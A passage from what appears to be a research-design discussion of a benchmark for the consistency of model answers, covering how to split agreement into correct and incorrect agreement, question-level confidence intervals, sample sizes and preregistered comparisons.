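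The benchmark should report accuracy next to agreement and split agreement into the chance that two runs are both right and the chance that they give the same wrong answer. In the worked example, the agreement rate of 0.80 after training might consist of 0.62 for right answers and 0.18 for wrong ones, and the rate of 0.82 with review added might consist of 0.72 and 0.10. Review would then barely change agreement, but it would replace many consistent errors with consistent correct answers.

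Confidence intervals should treat the question as the unit, because 40 answers to the same question are not independent. Kelly and colleagues do this by resampling whole families. The number of questions matters most for small effects. If the change in agreement due to review has a standard deviation of 0.25 across questions, 100 questions give a 95% interval of about ±0.05, which is far too wide to detect an effect of 0.02. About 600 questions narrow it to ±0.02, which would only just be enough. Familiar and unfamiliar topics would each need a set of this size.

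The experiment has three kinds of training and five ways to answer, which makes 15 cells and 105 possible pairwise comparisons. Some of these will look significant by chance, so the researchers should name the few that matter before they collect data. For the dispute between review and training, the most informative comparison is between real review and a review taken from another question, in the trained model, on topics the training did not cover.
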